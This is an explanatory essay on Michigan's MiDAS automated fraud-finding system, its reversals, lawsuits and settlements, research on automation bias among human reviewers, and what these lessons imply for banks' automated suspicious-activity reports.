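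The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the state had so far rechecked 14,454 of the fraud cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them.

| Why the state reversed the finding | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
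| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| The claimant had not received too much | 5% |
| A hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% |

The biggest cause of the errors was a bad rule, which even a careful investigator would have applied. The second was that nobody had spoken to the claimant. An investigator with time to call could have prevented the errors this caused.

It is unclear which cases a person decided. According to the August 2017 count, the software had resolved 64% of them, yet the agency had also estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might be automatic in the plaintiffs' sense. The share depends largely on how much a person must do before a case no longer counts as automatic. For Hyon Pak, another of the five claimants, an employee typed in his old paper answers and opened four cases, and about four hours later the software closed them all as fraud.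 One employee testified that she saw no sign of an automatic decision, and another swore that she had decided the cases herself.

Before MiDAS, the staff were apparently an obstacle to findings of fraud. The consultancy CSG told the agency that employees were reluctant to make such findings because they thought the penalties were too harsh, and it recommended changing this culture. Their reluctance probably let some people get away with fraud, but it also protected people who had made a mistake on a form.

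CSG suggested that an examiner review each decision the software recommended and get a manager's approval to depart from it. The agency instead let the software decide. CSG's version was also flawed, because examiners needed approval only when they disagreed with the software, which made it easier to agree.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

Claimants sued state officials in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. In November the US Department of Labor concluded that Michigan had broken federal law, partly because staff had not assessed people's credibility and intent before the state decided they had lied. A settlement in February 2017 required the state to recheck its findings, and by August it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

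Refunds didn't compensate people for what had happened in the meantime. Grant Bauserman had appealed on time through the agency's website, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund. Three months later it declared its findings void and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people in his position could sue the state for damages under its constitution. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept the test lower courts had been using and denied damages under it.

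The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Most of those affected got nothing from the settlement. An earlier ruling on deadlines had excluded anyone from whom the agency first took money before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* by the Michigan news service MIRS.

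In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors who ran the system were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs. The court reasoned that these four had received notices and a chance to appeal before the agency took anything from them, and that no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The software company, FAST, argued that it had only built what the agency ordered, but the district court refused to dismiss the claim against it on that ground. The case against the two contractors was still open when the appeals court ruled.

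### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Michigan's main remedy was to have trained staff make every finding of fraud. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that rules of this kind rely on an ability that people mostly lack. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world and sorted them by what they require people to do.

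Twenty policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can get round such a rule by having someone click a button. Another 14 emphasise that officials can overrule the software. Green replies that people are bad at judging when to overrule it. American judges, for example, often overrule recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

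The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They suggest reviewers should understand the software and weigh all relevant information. But in several studies Green cites, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

His second objection is that a reviewer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong face match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigation, though the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. In the MiDAS case, the contractors similarly argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claims.

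Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than leaving decisions to machines. An agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human reviewers will improve the decision. The public must then be able to examine the justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm without democratic approval. If people would have to overrule an algorithm constantly, the agency should improve it or drop it.

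A requirement to publish the system's rules and the evidence for them would probably have stopped MiDAS, because the agency would have had to explain why an unanswered email proves an intention to deceive. The requirement would be harder to apply to banks, because launderers could use published thresholds to avoid detection. A regulator could examine the evidence in confidence instead, but customers would then have to trust the regulator.

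Green's pessimism about reviewers seems too broad for a bank's investigators. He has shown that people are poor at correcting a prediction, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, but an investigator can sometimes check the facts by calling the customer. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His argument applies most strongly to a reviewer who only rereads the data the software has already processed.

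### Experiments on people who check software

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest measurements, an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly made by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

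| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These people were trained and looked at the evidence itself, but even the most experienced got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, the percentages should not be applied directly to hospitals, since the researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong.

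*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. They were far more likely to make an accurate decision with correct AI support, but incorrect support made them less accurate than no support at all. The review adds that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check.

In an experiment reported by the European Commission (EU Policy Lab, 2025), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or one that discriminated. They followed both equally often, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Replacing the discriminatory AI with the fair one did more than human oversight to reduce bias by gender, but it didn't reduce bias by nationality.

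Researchers at the University of Washington found a similar pattern when they asked people to choose three of five job candidates, first alone and then with simulated AI recommendations. The participants' choices followed the bias in the recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. One measure the researchers tried reduced the bias by 13%.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models significantly improved the work of less experienced doctors, but not that of specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the models' answers were biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested simulated parole decisions, and its title reports that explanations improved fairness, which counts against Green's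 view that explanations don't help. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which is imperfect because agreeing with a correct recommendation isn't a mistake.

Nearly all this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) complains that the field as a whole consists mostly of conceptual argument and controlled studies like these. Real reviewers may do better than participants in experiments, who can't ring the person in the file or ask a colleague. But they may also do worse, because they have quotas and have seen the same kind of alert many times.

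### When a reviewer can help

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An organisation can change all three.

The most useful change is probably to give reviewers evidence that the software didn't have. In Michigan this would have been the employer's weekly wage figures or a conversation with the claimant. Reviewers can also form a view before they see the software's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which forming a view first improved the decisions people made with an algorithm. A bank could show an investigator the restaurant owner's transactions and her file, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the risk score or the drafted report.

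None of this helps a reviewer who isn't allowed to act on what she finds. Michigan's employees had to follow rules that determined the answer. A reviewer needs the authority to close a case herself, and closing it should take no more paperwork than approving it.

She also needs time, which costs less than it may seem. Spending an hour on each of the 40,195 automatic findings would have taken about 21 people working for a year (at 1,875 hours each). At $100,000 per person, that would have cost $2.1 million, about a tenth of the settlement.

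Reviewers can't learn how far to trust the software unless someone tells them when they were wrong. The agency had some of this information because undeliverable letters kept coming back, but it didn't use them to correct its records, so when people didn't reply, it looked like confirmation of fraud. Bank investigators have a similar problem because they rarely hear what became of a report.

The software's error rate also affects how useful review is. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 20 a day will meet an error about once every ten weeks, and it is hard to stay alert for that long. If 85% are wrong, as in Michigan, the reviewer is doing nearly all the work and the agency should fix the rule. Review is most useful when errors are common enough to keep reviewers alert but the software is still accurate enough to save them work.

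### A penalty and a report

A MiDAS finding came with a bill, while a bank's report at most starts an inquiry. A wrong report therefore usually does less harm, and it is reasonable to require less evidence for filing. The 85% figure doesn't predict how many automatic bank reports would be unjustified, because structuring alerts use different data and have to meet a lower standard.

But a bank may also close a customer's account after filing a report. US examiners leave that decision to the bank. A customer who keeps setting off alerts takes up staff time, and each further report adds to the work. A small business may not bring in enough money to justify this. The restaurant owner probably has no relationship team to argue for her, unlike Bank of America's car-auction customer.

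There seems to be no public figure for how many reported customers lose their accounts. Even a total would be hard to interpret, because the deposits that led to the report might have led the bank to close the account anyway. To isolate the effect of the report, one would have to compare reported customers with others who set off similar alerts but whom the bank decided not to report. Banks could do this without identifying anyone.

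If the bank closes her account, the owner might not be able to pay her staff or receive card payments until another bank accepts her. She may never learn that her cash deposits were the reason, so she can't use her insurance certificate to explain them.

MiDAS also shows a risk in one possible safeguard, which is to have a bank's software ask customers where their cash came from before it files a report. A customer who receives an email that says only "You have a new message" may not open it for weeks. The software could then truthfully report that she "provided no explanation", and a detective might take that as a sign of guilt. If a customer doesn't reply, the bank should have someone phone her.

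Michigan's errors became public because the agency took people's money. Those people appealed and sued, and the state had to reopen more than 60,000 cases. A bank's customers have no comparable way to discover a bad reporting rule, because the reports are secret and take nothing from them directly. A bank could therefore file mostly unfounded automatic reports for years without receiving a complaint.
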